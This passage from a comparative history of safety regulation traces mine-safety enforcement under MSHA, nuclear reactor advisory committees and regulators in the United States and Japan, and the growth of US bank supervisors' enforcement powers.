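American mining became far less deadly during these years. More than 2,000 coal miners died each year in the decade before 1910. Deaths in all kinds of mining fell from 272 in 1977 to 86 in 2000. MSHA describes this 68% fall as a sharp drop "under the Mine Act", but the act was only one of several changes.

Employment in American coal mining also fell by more than half during the 1950s, as machines replaced hand loading and customers switched to oil and gas. Deaths would therefore have fallen steeply after 1952 even if Congress had passed nothing. Deaths per hour worked are a fairer measure of what inspectors achieved than deaths per ton. If a machine lets a miner produce twice as much coal in an hour, and an hour underground remains as dangerous, deaths per ton fall by half while deaths per hour do not change. Even deaths per hour, however, can fall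 for reasons unrelated to inspectors.

One such reason was the move to surface mining, where there is no roof to fall and gas does not build up in tunnels. Orders for large draglines, which strip the ground above a seam, rose from 16 in 1969 to 43 in 1973 and 106 in 1974, and about 90% of these machines went to the North American coal industry, according to Coal Age. As miners moved from underground to surface work, the average risk would have fallen even if neither kind of mine became safer. Since the 1969 act took effect as this shift sped up, national death rates cannot be used to separate the act's effect from the shift's. The 1952 act is easier to judge. Its stop orders addressed dangers that caused only about 7% of deaths, so any large fall in total deaths soon afterwards must have come mainly from something else.

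### A power unused for 33 years

The Scotia mine in eastern Kentucky exploded on 9 March 1976 and again two days later, killing 23 miners and three mine inspectors. Inspectors had cited it for serious violations many times. The company would correct each violation and then let it happen again, according to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013). Inspectors could already order miners out over repeated and inexcusable failures, but the accident investigation showed that the enforcement system could not deal with Scotia's recurring violations.

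Congress responded in the 1977 act with a power aimed at mines that showed a "pattern of violations". It applies to violations that could contribute significantly and substantially to a hazard, which inspectors call S&S violations. Once MSHA gives a mine notice of a pattern, every further S&S violation brings a withdrawal order, which stays in place until the company has removed the danger. The mine leaves this status only after a complete inspection finds no S&S violations.

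The act left MSHA to define a pattern of violations. The agency proposed rules in August 1980 but withdrew them in February 1985 after commenters attacked them as complex, statistical and vague. It proposed new rules in 1989 and published the final version on 31 July 1990. *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010), an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, found that MSHA had used these rules to impose two limits on itself that were not in the act. MSHA could count only citations that had become final, which gave companies a reason to contest every citation. It also had to warn a mine of a "potential" pattern and give it time to improve before issuing a notice.

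For nearly 17 years after that, MSHA's district offices were supposed to screen every mine annually, but they never placed one in pattern status. Most district managers told the auditors that their offices had since destroyed the files, so nobody can tell how close any mine came.

After fatal accidents at the Sago, Darby and Aracoma mines in 2006, MSHA replaced local judgement with computer screening. Five rounds between 2007 and 2009 identified 89 mines. Managers excused 21 of them, including 10 only because headquarters had capped the number of mines each office could take on. The other 68 received warning letters, and district managers recommended 9 of them for a pattern notice. MSHA issued one notice, in 2008, but did not enforce it because the Review Commission then modified some of the citations behind it.

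MSHA did not tell companies what a pattern was until 1990, so fear of the power cannot explain why it went unused before then. Fear only partly explains why it went unused later, because MSHA's managers thought nine mines had not improved enough. The auditors blamed a lack of leadership and priority under successive administrations, which had let the rulemaking stall while industry and unions made competing demands.

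### Upper Big Branch and the 2013 rule

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Eight days later the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) discovered that a programming error had left the mine off its latest list of mines with a potential pattern of violations. An inspector had collected dust samples there on 15 March, but the laboratory didn't send him the results until 8 April, three days after the explosion. In September the auditors had no evidence that coal dust had contributed to the explosion, but MSHA's investigation later concluded that it had.

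Correct software might not have saved the mine. It would have led to a warning letter and an evaluation period, and none of the 68 mines that received such a letter between 2007 and 2009 faced a withdrawal order under the pattern power. The letters did have some effect, though. According to MSHA, 94% of the warned mines still operating at the next evaluation had cut their rate of S&S violations by at least 30%.

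The power took full effect in April 2011. On 12 April, MSHA (2011) announced that two coal mines, Abner Branch Rider in Kentucky and Apache in West Virginia, were the first in the history of the act to be subject to it. MSHA had inspected ten mines after warning them, and eight had met their targets. At the other two, the rate of S&S violations had risen by 5% and 6%. Within a month of the notice, inspectors had issued ten withdrawal orders at Abner Branch Rider.

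The force-to-use interval was about 33 years counted from the 1977 act, or 20 and a half years from October 1990, when the rules took effect. Counting the abandoned notice of 2008 as the first use would shorten either figure by about three years. MSHA issued the 2011 notices 372 days after the Upper Big Branch explosion. It used improved screening criteria, but the 1990 rules were still in force, so the limits in those rules had made the power hard to use but not unusable.

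MSHA then removed both limits. The new rule, which took effect on 25 March 2013, lets the agency count citations before they become final and abolishes the warning stage. The Upper Big Branch explosion added to the pressure for this change, but MSHA had begun discussing a revision five months earlier, in November 2009.

Mining companies objected that they would face one of MSHA's toughest sanctions without fair notice or a chance to correct the agency's data. They also argued that the warnings worked, citing the 94% figure. MSHA answered that the improvement often did not last. Of the 62 operators that received letters, 13 had worsened enough within about two years to warrant another. Part of the original improvement may also have been a statistical effect, since mines selected during an unusually bad period tend to look better later even if nothing is done. In response to the complaint about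 notice, MSHA pointed to an online tool that lets companies check their own records against the criteria every month. The objection about data had some basis, because the auditors had found errors in the old screening program that could wrongly put a mine on the list or leave one off.

The dispute went to the Review Commission, where Jordan, Young and colleagues upheld the rule as valid on its face in *Brody Mining, LLC*. The pattern criteria were still in the federal code in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Pattern criteria*. They require MSHA to review mines' records at least once a year.

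## Nuclear safety reviewers in the United States and Japan, 1947 to 2026

The United States has had an advisory committee on reactor safety since June 1947 and a licensing authority since 1954, and the two have always been separate. After 79 years, the committee, now called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), still cannot refuse or stop anything. People living near reactors waited much less for a body with binding power. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which the committee advised, gained the power to refuse a licence in the same law that first let private companies run reactors, and no accident prompted that law. Japan also kept its adviser separate from its licensing authority, and it abolished both after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011.

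### Advisers to the owner

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to produce nuclear weapons, and gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials and the plants that used them. In June 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller, who said it was "about as popular—and as necessary—as a traffic cop", according to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023). A second committee followed in late 1950 to advise on where to put reactors. The AEC merged the two in July 1953 to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which still has that name, according to *ACRS History*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors today.

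While the government owned every reactor, the committee advised it on its own reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both protecting the public from these reactors and encouraging companies to build them. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) says that the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion.

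A company needed a construction permit first and an operating licence later. The AEC had only recently hired its own staff to evaluate hazards, so it relied heavily on the committee's part-time outside experts.

### Fermi-1, 1956

In January 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later known as Fermi-1, was a fast breeder, a type that makes new nuclear fuel as it runs. It would use liquid sodium as a coolant and be far larger than any fast breeder yet operated.

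The AEC's small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho had recently raised concerns. A reactor is easier to control if its chain reaction slows as the core heats up, but under some conditions the Idaho reactor's sped up. During a test of this behaviour on 29 November 1955, an operator misunderstood an order and used the slower of two shutdown methods. A scientist noticed and used the faster one. Part of the core melted in the incident, which lasted about two seconds, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history sponsored by the NRC.

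The committee reviewed the Lake Erie application on 3 June 1956 and reported to the AEC in a letter dated 6 June. It found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at the site without danger to the public, though it knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe. It also doubted that enough evidence would exist by the planned start in 1959 or 1960 unless the AEC expanded its own research. The members wanted proof that the reaction would slow as the reactor heated up, and tests of whether melted fuel could collect at the bottom, restart the chain reaction and break open the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material.

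The reviewers disagreed about how likely the experiments were to settle these doubts. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, said he was about 95% confident that they would, but put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50%. He still considered the lack of a prototype a serious argument against a licence. He wrote that experiments could answer the questions engineers had thought of, but that new technologies always brought surprises, many of them from details that looked trivial.

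### Withholding the letter

The committee's letter might have stayed private if two AEC commissioners had not testified to a House subcommittee about funding. On 28 June the chairman, Lewis Strauss, while defending the pace of private reactor construction, said that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to permit the reactor. The next day Thomas Murray, who often clashed with Strauss, read out the committee's conclusions to support a request for more research funds.

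Murray also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Anderson asked for the letter. The AEC sent it on 13 July and asked the committee to treat it as "administratively confidential", and the committee sent it back. The AEC also refused to give a copy to the governor of Michigan, where the reactor was to be built.

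According to Mazuzan and Walker, AEC officials had several reasons for secrecy. The general manager, Kenneth Fields, thought that companies applying for licences would doubt the agency's ability to keep confidences. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, said he had understood the letter quite differently after discussing it with committee members, and he expected outsiders to misread it. Commissioner Willard Libby worried that publicity would cause trouble whenever the AEC had to decide against its advisers. Libby's worry was an argument for publication, because the public most needs the advice when the agency wants to depart from it.

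On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for the permit, with Murray against. He asked for the press release to mention the split vote. The others refused, but they added the word "conditional" to the permit, although AEC rules already made every such permit conditional. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before the company had met reasonable safety requirements. But he argued that waiting might delay an important programme and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August. It released the committee's letter on 9 October, 125 days after the committee wrote it and 66 days after issuing the permit.

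A week later, the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against their advice, since the company and the agency had both promised more experiments. The committee had never plainly recommended refusing a construction permit, and Brooks said he did not know whether the AEC should issue one. The disagreement was about when the evidence had to arrive. AEC staff would accept it as long as it came before the reactor started. By then the company would have spent far more than the $8 million it had spent by June 1956, and a refusal would have been much harder.

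Three labour unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld it. Fermi-1 began operating in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium, and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident was the sort of surprise Brooks had described, though it cannot show whether a prototype would have revealed that fault.

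### The law of 1957

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, a reference to the old English court that met in secret, and ordered a study of the AEC's licensing. On 21 March 1957 he introduced a bill to establish the ACRS in law. The committee would have fifteen members and would have to review every application for a power or test reactor. The bill would also make the committee's reports public and require the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application.

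The AEC resisted, and its lawyers said that compulsory hearings would cause long delays and that Congress would find the requirement hard to repeal once it was no longer useful. They offered to publish summaries of the safety issues and to hold hearings on request. Most of the committee's members also opposed routine release of their proceedings. Price feared that safety reports written for the public would be less candid, and Libby thought good experts might decline to serve if their individual positions became known.

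Fields put the choice more sharply in October 1956. If the committee was purely advisory, he said, its reports should stay private, but if its opinion in effect decided licences, it ought to be a statutory body. In September 1957 Congress took a third course, giving the committee statutory footing and making its reports public but leaving the decision with the AEC. The committee's statutory duty was, and still is, to "advise the Commission" (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*). The AEC could still license a reactor that the committee thought dangerous, but the public could now learn of the committee's objections.

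The law came 394 days after the Fermi-1 permit and a little over ten years after the first committee met. Congress was angry that the AEC had refused to share the committee's doubts, which the partial meltdown in Idaho had helped form. No accident at a licensed reactor prompted the law. According to Nuclear News, its purpose was to prevent a repeat of the AEC's conduct.

Secrecy alone might not have led Congress to act. Two earlier permits issued by the same procedure had drawn no protest, though they were for water-cooled reactors, which engineers understood better. The dispute also came in an election year, 1956. House Republicans had just narrowly defeated a Democratic bill for government-built power reactors, and Anderson had a long-running personal feud with Strauss. On the day of the permit, Anderson and his ally Chet Holifield met a union official to discuss how to stop the project.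 The provisions then became part of the Price-Anderson bill, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. They were difficult to block because the AEC and the industry badly wanted the bill.

### The promoter and the regulator

Anderson had also suggested splitting the AEC, so that the people who licensed reactors would not also be responsible for promoting them. AEC officials answered that good scientists would not want to work for an agency that only regulated. They added that regulators would lose daily contact with the AEC's laboratories, and that somebody had to weigh the risks of nuclear power against its benefits. David Toll, who wrote the Joint Committee's study, found these arguments fairly persuasive for a young industry but expected them to weaken once nuclear power was commercial.

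The AEC commissioners had a clear conflict of interest in the Fermi-1 case because they were judging the reactor's safety while trying to prove that private companies could develop nuclear power. Congress split the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, a year after mine inspectors were moved out of the Bureau of Mines over a similar conflict. The new NRC took over licensing and the ACRS, whose statutory duties did not change.

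The eighteen years between Anderson's suggestion and the act were a wait for a regulator with no other job, not for binding power, because the AEC had been able to refuse licences throughout. No disaster ended the wait, but Walker describes an agency under sharp criticism from both sides of the debate over nuclear power.

### What published advice achieved

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt, so designers add an emergency core cooling system to pump in more water. By the mid-1960s companies were proposing much larger reactors, and the ACRS became concerned that a molten core could break through the containment if this system failed.

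The committee pressed for better systems and got them quickly. By August 1966 General Electric had proposed a second way of flooding the core at its Dresden-3 reactor in Illinois, along with automatic valves to lower the pressure so that water could get in. Westinghouse, the other main manufacturer, added tanks of reserve water later that year. The committee also pushed the AEC to set up a task force on meltdowns, led by the former ACRS member William Ergen. The task force reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was improbable but could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. In a letter of 26 February 1968 the committee asked for a vigorous research programme on meltdowns. According to Nuclear News, this advice helped lead to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which pioneered estimating the probability of reactor accidents. The AEC's successor published the final version in 1975.

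Emergency cooling was one of many subjects on which the committee pushed the AEC and the manufacturers.

| First raised | Danger | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Radiation damage to the steel vessel around the core | A general report on vessels in 1965 |
| 1964 | Pressure forcing a control rod out of the core | Designs that limited the effect of losing one rod, or held the rods in place |
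| 1966 | Weak plans for emergencies | An AEC study, and later an appendix to its regulations |
| 1969 | Failure of the automatic shutdown system | An NRC rule in 1984 |

The manufacturers responded within months because they needed licences. The committee had no power over General Electric, but the AEC did, and an unfavourable public letter from the committee would have been awkward for both the company and the AEC. British railway inspectors had similar influence over companies that wanted a new act of Parliament. The agency acted more slowly on advice that required it to spend money or write a rule. The NRC issued its rule on shutdown failures fifteen years after the committee raised the danger, and a year after the automatic shutdown system failed twice at the Salem plant in New Jersey.

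*Nuclear News* is a magazine of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, and its history of the ACRS is admiring. The AEC's staff might have demanded some of these changes anyway. Still, the committee warned of several dangers years before any of them caused a serious accident.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a series of equipment failures and human errors led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling system started automatically, as designed, but the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the flow of water, which left the core partly uncovered. Their error limited the benefit of the better cooling equipment that the committee had helped to get. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and the effects on public health were very minor.

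*Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) traces much of today's American nuclear safety system to the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a separate enforcement office, and basing inspectors permanently at each plant became a normal part of its work. In June 1980, about fifteen months after the accident, Congress raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. The NRC could already fine companies and shut down reactors, so these changes strengthened its existing binding powers.

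The ACRS remained advisory. On 16 May 1979, seven weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, it recommended that the NRC set numerical safety goals, which are limits on the risk a reactor may pose. It conceded that risk estimates were so uncertain that engineers would often have to rely mainly on judgement, but thought a number would give them something to judge against. The ACRS drafted the first set of goals itself in 1980, and the NRC based its later policy on them.

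### Japan's advisory commission, 1978 to 2012

Japan created its Nuclear Safety Commission in October 1978, four years after its first nuclear-powered ship, the *Mutsu*, leaked radiation on a test voyage. Until then, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission had advised on both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Ministries licensed reactors, and the new commission checked their safety reviews and wrote guides for them, but it could not give orders to a power company.

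On 30 September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura poured too much uranium solution into a tank and started a chain reaction that killed two of them. The government tightened inspections and passed a law on nuclear emergencies. In 2001 it brought most nuclear regulation together in a new agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The advisory commission gained more staff but no binding powers.

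The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators and switchgear. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

Unlike Britain's railway inspectors, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had not spent years asking for the missing precautions. Its 1990 design guide said that plants need not plan for a long loss of power, since engineers could expect to restore either the grid connection or the emergency generators. In 1992 it encouraged companies to prepare voluntarily for severe accidents. In 2006 it asked for plants to withstand even very unlikely tsunamis. The government told companies to check their existing plants against the new guide, but the owner of the Fukushima plant had not finished its check when the tsunami struck. Binding powers might have sped up that check,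 but they would not have corrected the 1990 guide, because the commission's advice was wrong. The commission's chairman, Haruki Madarame, acknowledged serious flaws in its guides at a parliamentary inquiry in February 2012.

The ACRS had dealt with a comparable danger in 1964, when it reviewed a reactor proposed for Malibu, California. Consultants disagreed about how high a tsunami might reach, and the committee declined to choose between them and asked for more study. It also advised placing the emergency power supply high enough to stay dry, waterproofing it, and making sure the plant could cool itself without outside electricity. Opponents defeated the project, largely over earthquakes, so the advice was never tested there.

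Neither country's expert committee had a veto, so the lack of a veto cannot explain why the American committee gave better advice on this point. The relationship between regulators and companies may matter more. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, told Nilsen that the disaster followed years of collusion between Japan's government and the plant's owner, including "self-inspections" that missed safety problems.

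Japan's parliament passed a law on 20 June 2012 that abolished both the advisory commission and the ministry's agency. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced them on 19 September. The law passed 467 days after the Fukushima disaster and took effect 91 days later, for a total of 558 days. The advisory commission had existed for almost 34 years, but the public's wait was shorter than that because ministries had been able to refuse licences all along. The change was mainly meant to take regulation away from a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The United States had separated regulation from promotion 38 years earlier, without a disaster prompting it.

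The new authority could also make existing reactors meet new standards, which was important because nearly all of Japan's reactors were already built. In May 2013 it used its binding powers to order the operator of the Monju fast breeder reactor to stop preparing for a restart, because the operator had missed equipment inspections.

### Cutting the American committee to its statute

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. It directs that the staff and functions of the ACRS "be reduced to the minimum necessary" to meet its statutory obligations, and that its licensing reviews focus on novel issues (Federal Register, 2025). The President could not abolish the committee by order, because the act of 1957 requires it to exist. But the act sets a maximum of fifteen members and no minimum, and many of the committee's functions were based only on the NRC's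 own rules.

By April 2026 the committee was limiting itself to "statutorily required functions", as it told the NRC's chairman in minutes certified by ACRS (2026). In July it reviewed a major rewrite of the licensing rules but looked only at the "unique, novel, and noteworthy" aspects of five topics, according to an ACRS letter. The transcript of the NRC's *737th Meeting, Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026) lists nine members that month.

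The NRC moved to make the change permanent in a rule published on 17 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the NRC will no longer have to send the committee any applications to extend the lives of old reactors. The committee will also lose its three-yearly review of the NRC's safety research and the right to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would write the order's restrictions on the committee into law, but the Senate has not yet acted on it.

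The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the rule will focus the committee's expertise where it matters most and help the agency make timely decisions. Gregory Halnon, who chairs the ACRS, has said the rule reflects the committee's mission to advise on the safety of advanced reactors. These arguments have some merit. Outside experts are most likely to see what the staff have missed when a design is new, as at Fermi-1, and a committee that reviews everything may hold up routine applications. The NRC expects the rule to save $16.1 million in total, or about $390,000 a year by one of its two methods of calculation.

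A reviewer often finds out that something is noteworthy only by reviewing it. One of the committee's best-known later contributions concerned debris that can clog the screens protecting an ordinary reactor's emergency cooling pumps after a pipe break. According to Nuclear News, the committee was the first to recognise that installing a larger screen, the obvious remedy, could let more fibres through and cause trouble further along. The new rule also excludes emergency planning outside the plant from the committee's reviews, although this was one of the subjects on which it had pressed the AEC in 1966. The NRC can still ask for the committee's advice on any of these matters, but the agency will choose when to hear criticism.

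The NRC has also been reducing its own scrutiny. In March 2026 Nilsen reported, based on an internal document, a proposal to cut the NRC's annual inspection hours by 40%. The inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. The NRC can still refuse a licence or close a reactor, but with fewer inspection hours it will have less evidence for those decisions.

India changed its law in the opposite direction in December 2025, when the SHANTI Act gave its Atomic Energy Regulatory Board a statutory basis after 42 years. The Board had existed under a government order since 1983 and could already grant and withdraw permission to run nuclear plants, but it answered to a commission whose chairman also headed the department responsible for building them. The act was part of a plan to bring private companies into nuclear power. It mainly made the Board's position more secure, since a government can withdraw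 its own order much more easily than it can repeal an act of parliament.

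## Bank supervisors in the United States and Europe, 1933 to 2026

American bank supervisors could put a bank out of business long before they could order it to change its practices. Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933 to insure savings, and two years later let it withdraw a bank's insurance. The FDIC could not order a bank to stop a particular practice until 16 October 1966, 33 years after its creation. Congress gave the same power that day to the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had supervised nationally chartered banks for 103 years. In the United States the existing supervisors received the power, whereas Europe's committee of bank supervisors waited seven years and was then replaced by a new body.

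Supervisors focus much of their attention on capital, the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. A bank with $100 million in assets and $92 million in debts has $8 million in capital, and can lose that much on bad loans before it owes more than it owns.

### A sanction too severe to use

In its first months the FDIC's main power was to decide which banks to admit to deposit insurance. The Board of Trade had a similar power over British railway lines that had not yet opened. According to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Supervision*, the agency had about three months to examine 7,834 state-chartered banks before insurance began in January 1934. It turned down 977, nearly all of them insolvent, then helped them find new capital until only 140 could not qualify. But politics weakened the admission test for banks under the other federal supervisors. The Treasury certified as many as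 2,000 of these banks as sound when they did not deserve it, after a government lending agency promised to make them sound within six months.

At first, the FDIC could do little about an insured bank except try to persuade it. *Financially Distressed Banks* (Curry, O'Keefe and colleagues, 1999) dates the power to end a bank's insurance to the Banking Act of 1933. The FDIC history dates it to the Banking Act of 1935 and describes the agency's coercion as "toothless" for its first twenty months. The later date is more likely because it fits the twenty months exactly.

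Ending a bank's deposit insurance was slow. The FDIC first notified the bank's main supervisor, and the bank then had up to 120 days to correct the problem. If a new examination found the problem uncorrected, the FDIC gave 30 days' notice and held a hearing. Existing deposits stayed insured for two more years, but new deposits were uninsured. Few people would put money into such a bank, so losing insurance usually forced it to close.

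From 1934 to 1982 the FDIC began only 281 proceedings to end a bank's insurance, fewer than six a year. In about half, the bank corrected its faults, and in most of the others it merged or closed before the FDIC set a date for the insurance to end. The insurance ended, or the bank closed after the FDIC had set a date, in only 15 cases. The threat worked on some banks, but it was no use against a careless lending policy or a dishonest manager at a bank that was otherwise worth saving.

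Supervisors therefore relied on persuasion, which they called "jawboning", and whatever other leverage they had. According to Curry and colleagues, they subjected uncooperative banks to long or special examinations, sometimes at the banks' expense. When a bank wanted permission to open a branch or merge, they could first demand changes elsewhere in its business. The Board of Trade had done the same with railway companies that needed a private act of Parliament.

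No more than five banks failed in any year of the 1950s, but this is weak evidence that supervisors could manage with persuasion alone, because banks were taking few risks. At the end of 1944, cash and government bonds made up 79% of their assets, and loans did not reach half until the early 1960s. According to the FDIC history, most bankers also accepted strict supervision because the same rules protected them from competition.

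### Orders and removals, 1966

The U.S. *Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966* introduced the cease-and-desist order, which can forbid an unsafe practice and require the bank to repair the damage, for example by reducing its bad loans to a stated amount. The supervisor serves a notice of charges and sets a hearing 30 to 60 days later. The bank can challenge the resulting order in a federal appeals court, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

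If waiting for a hearing could lead to insolvency or serious losses, the supervisor can issue a temporary order that takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to block the order. These temporary orders are the closest banking equivalent to the orders mine inspectors use to withdraw miners from danger.

The act also let supervisors remove a bank's officers and directors, but only for conduct involving personal dishonesty. An officer who ignored a removal order could go to prison for up to a year.

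Congress initially granted these powers only until 30 June 1972, after which the act's last section would restore the old law. The FDIC issued its first cease-and-desist order only in 1971, about five years after gaining the power. Congress let the powers continue, and in 1982 the agency issued a record 69 orders.

Curry and colleagues say that Congress acted because it thought the enforcement laws were weak, and they don't link the act to any particular failure. Without a clear harm that prompted the act, we can't measure the interval between harm and law. The case for the act could be made without a disaster, because supervisors plainly lacked powers between a friendly talk with a bank and measures that would destroy it.

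### A failure in San Diego and the fines of 1978

United States National Bank in San Diego failed in 1973. C. Arnholt Smith, who controlled the bank, had used it to lend enormous sums to his other businesses. Federal law limited loans to a bank's affiliates, but a company counted as an affiliate only if the person who controlled it held more than half the bank's voting shares, and Smith did not directly hold that many. His Westgate-California group also avoided the limit on loans to a single borrower, because its subsidiaries borrowed separately and the parent company did not borrow.

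When the FDIC's chairman asked the Senate for more powers in March 1976, he said that insiders' dealings with their own banks had contributed significantly to more than half of all bank failures since 1960 (Barnett, 1976, *Statement on S. 2304, 94th Congress*). The FDIC expected those failures to cost its insurance fund over $175 million, and it had set aside $150 million for the San Diego bank alone.

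Barnett described two weaknesses in the 1966 act. A cease-and-desist order could reverse an illegal loan and forbid another, but it imposed no penalty for the first. An owner short of money could therefore break the rules and risk little more than having to undo the transaction. Supervisors also could not remove a manager for gross negligence, even repeated gross negligence, unless they could prove dishonesty. The three federal supervisors had drafted the bill together. Barnett hoped fines would mainly deter, so that supervisors would rarely have to impose them.

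Congress granted most of these powers in the Financial Institutions Regulatory and Interest Rate Control Act of 1978. Supervisors could now fine banks and individuals, usually about $1,000 a day and in some cases up to $10,000. They could issue cease-and-desist orders against individual officers and directors as well as against the bank, and remove those who had wilfully disregarded the bank's safety.

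The act came about five years after the San Diego failure, but a second scandal also contributed to it. In September 1977 Bert Lance, President Carter's budget director, resigned after a controversy over overdrafts and insider loans at Georgia banks he had run. Measured from his resignation, the harm-to-law interval is just over a year. The San Diego failure is a better starting point for the fines and wider removal powers, because it had already led supervisors to ask for them in 1975.

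### From a board resolution to an order

Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating is called CAMELS, after the six things they assess: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank rated 4 or 5 is a "problem bank". At the FDIC, a rating of 3 normally leads to an informal action, and a 4 or 5 to a formal one.

| Action | What happens | Enforceable in court? |
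|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The bank's directors adopt a plan with deadlines | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Supervisors draft an agreement and each director signs it | No |
| Written agreement | The bank signs a formal agreement, used by the Federal Reserve and the OCC | Yes |
| Cease-and-desist order | The supervisor orders changes, by consent or after a hearing | Yes |
| Removal or fine | The supervisor acts against a person or imposes a penalty | Yes |
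| End of deposit insurance | The FDIC withdraws its guarantee | Yes |
| Conservatorship or receivership | The authority that chartered the bank takes it from its owners | Yes |

The first two are informal, and supervisors do not announce them, whereas they have had to publish formal actions since August 1989. A memorandum can look much like a cease-and-desist order and may contain the same instructions, but a bank that ignores it breaks a promise without breaking the law. It is more than advice because the supervisor can go on to issue an order.

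Banks rarely make supervisors prove their case. They consent to nearly all cease-and-desist orders, according to *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA* (Willardson and Brunmeier, 2006). A bank that consents avoids a hearing and admits no wrongdoing.

A bank usually does not receive the formal order until at least six to nine months after the examination, according to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, a study of the banking crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s. This delay is separate from the wait between a body's founding and its gaining binding powers, because the supervisor already has the power and knows about the problem but still has to draft, review and negotiate the order. Temporary orders avoid most of that delay, but the FDIC issued only 96 of them between 1980 and 1996, compared with 1,637 ordinary cease-and-desist orders.

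### Capital directives and missing examiners

A 1983 court ruling showed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) that a cease-and-desist order might not be enough to make a bank hold more capital. The OCC had ordered the First National Bank of Bellaire, in Texas, to keep its capital above a set percentage of its assets. A federal appeals court struck out that requirement because the OCC had not shown that the bank's existing capital level was unsafe.

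Congress reversed the effect of this ruling within the year. The International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983 let supervisors set a minimum for each bank and treat any shortfall as an unsafe practice in itself. They could then issue a capital directive, enforceable in court like a final cease-and-desist order. The act was mainly a response to the debt crisis that began when Mexico could not pay its foreign lenders in 1982, but it also gave supervisors an early chance to fix the problem Bellaire had created. The FDIC used the new power sparingly, issuing 13 capital directives by the end of 1996.

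Supervisors lost examiners during the years they were gaining powers. The FDIC and the OCC froze hiring, partly because Presidents Carter and Reagan wanted a smaller government and partly because the agencies expected computer analysis of banks' reports to replace many visits. From 1979 to 1984 the number of federal and state examiners fell by 14%, from 7,165 to 6,132. The average time between examinations rose from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986. At the end of 1986, 1,814 of the FDIC's commercial banks had gone three years without an examination.

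The number of problem banks rose from 217 in 1980 to 1,140 in 1985. Supervisors moved experienced staff to the Midwest and Southwest, where banks were failing, and left fewer in New England, where the next crisis was about to begin. FDIC researchers later called the staffing cuts a failure. Supervisors can issue an order only after someone finds the problem, and training a new examiner took three to five years.

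More than 1,500 banks and nearly 1,400 thrifts (savings institutions that mostly make home loans) failed between 1980 and 1993. Congress responded to the thrift failures with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 9 August 1989. The act raised the maximum fine to $1 million a day for knowingly breaking the law and causing a substantial loss. It also allowed supervisors to act against a bank's outside lawyers, accountants and consultants who knowingly or recklessly took part in violations.

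### Prompt corrective action

By 1991 many in Congress thought the supervisors had enough powers and had been too slow to use them. Supervisors have reasons to wait, since a bank failure suggests that supervision was poor, and an agency that charters banks may be reluctant to close one. The OCC had also made its own task harder by counting a bank's reserves for future loan losses as capital, so a national bank could stay open until both its capital and its reserves were gone.

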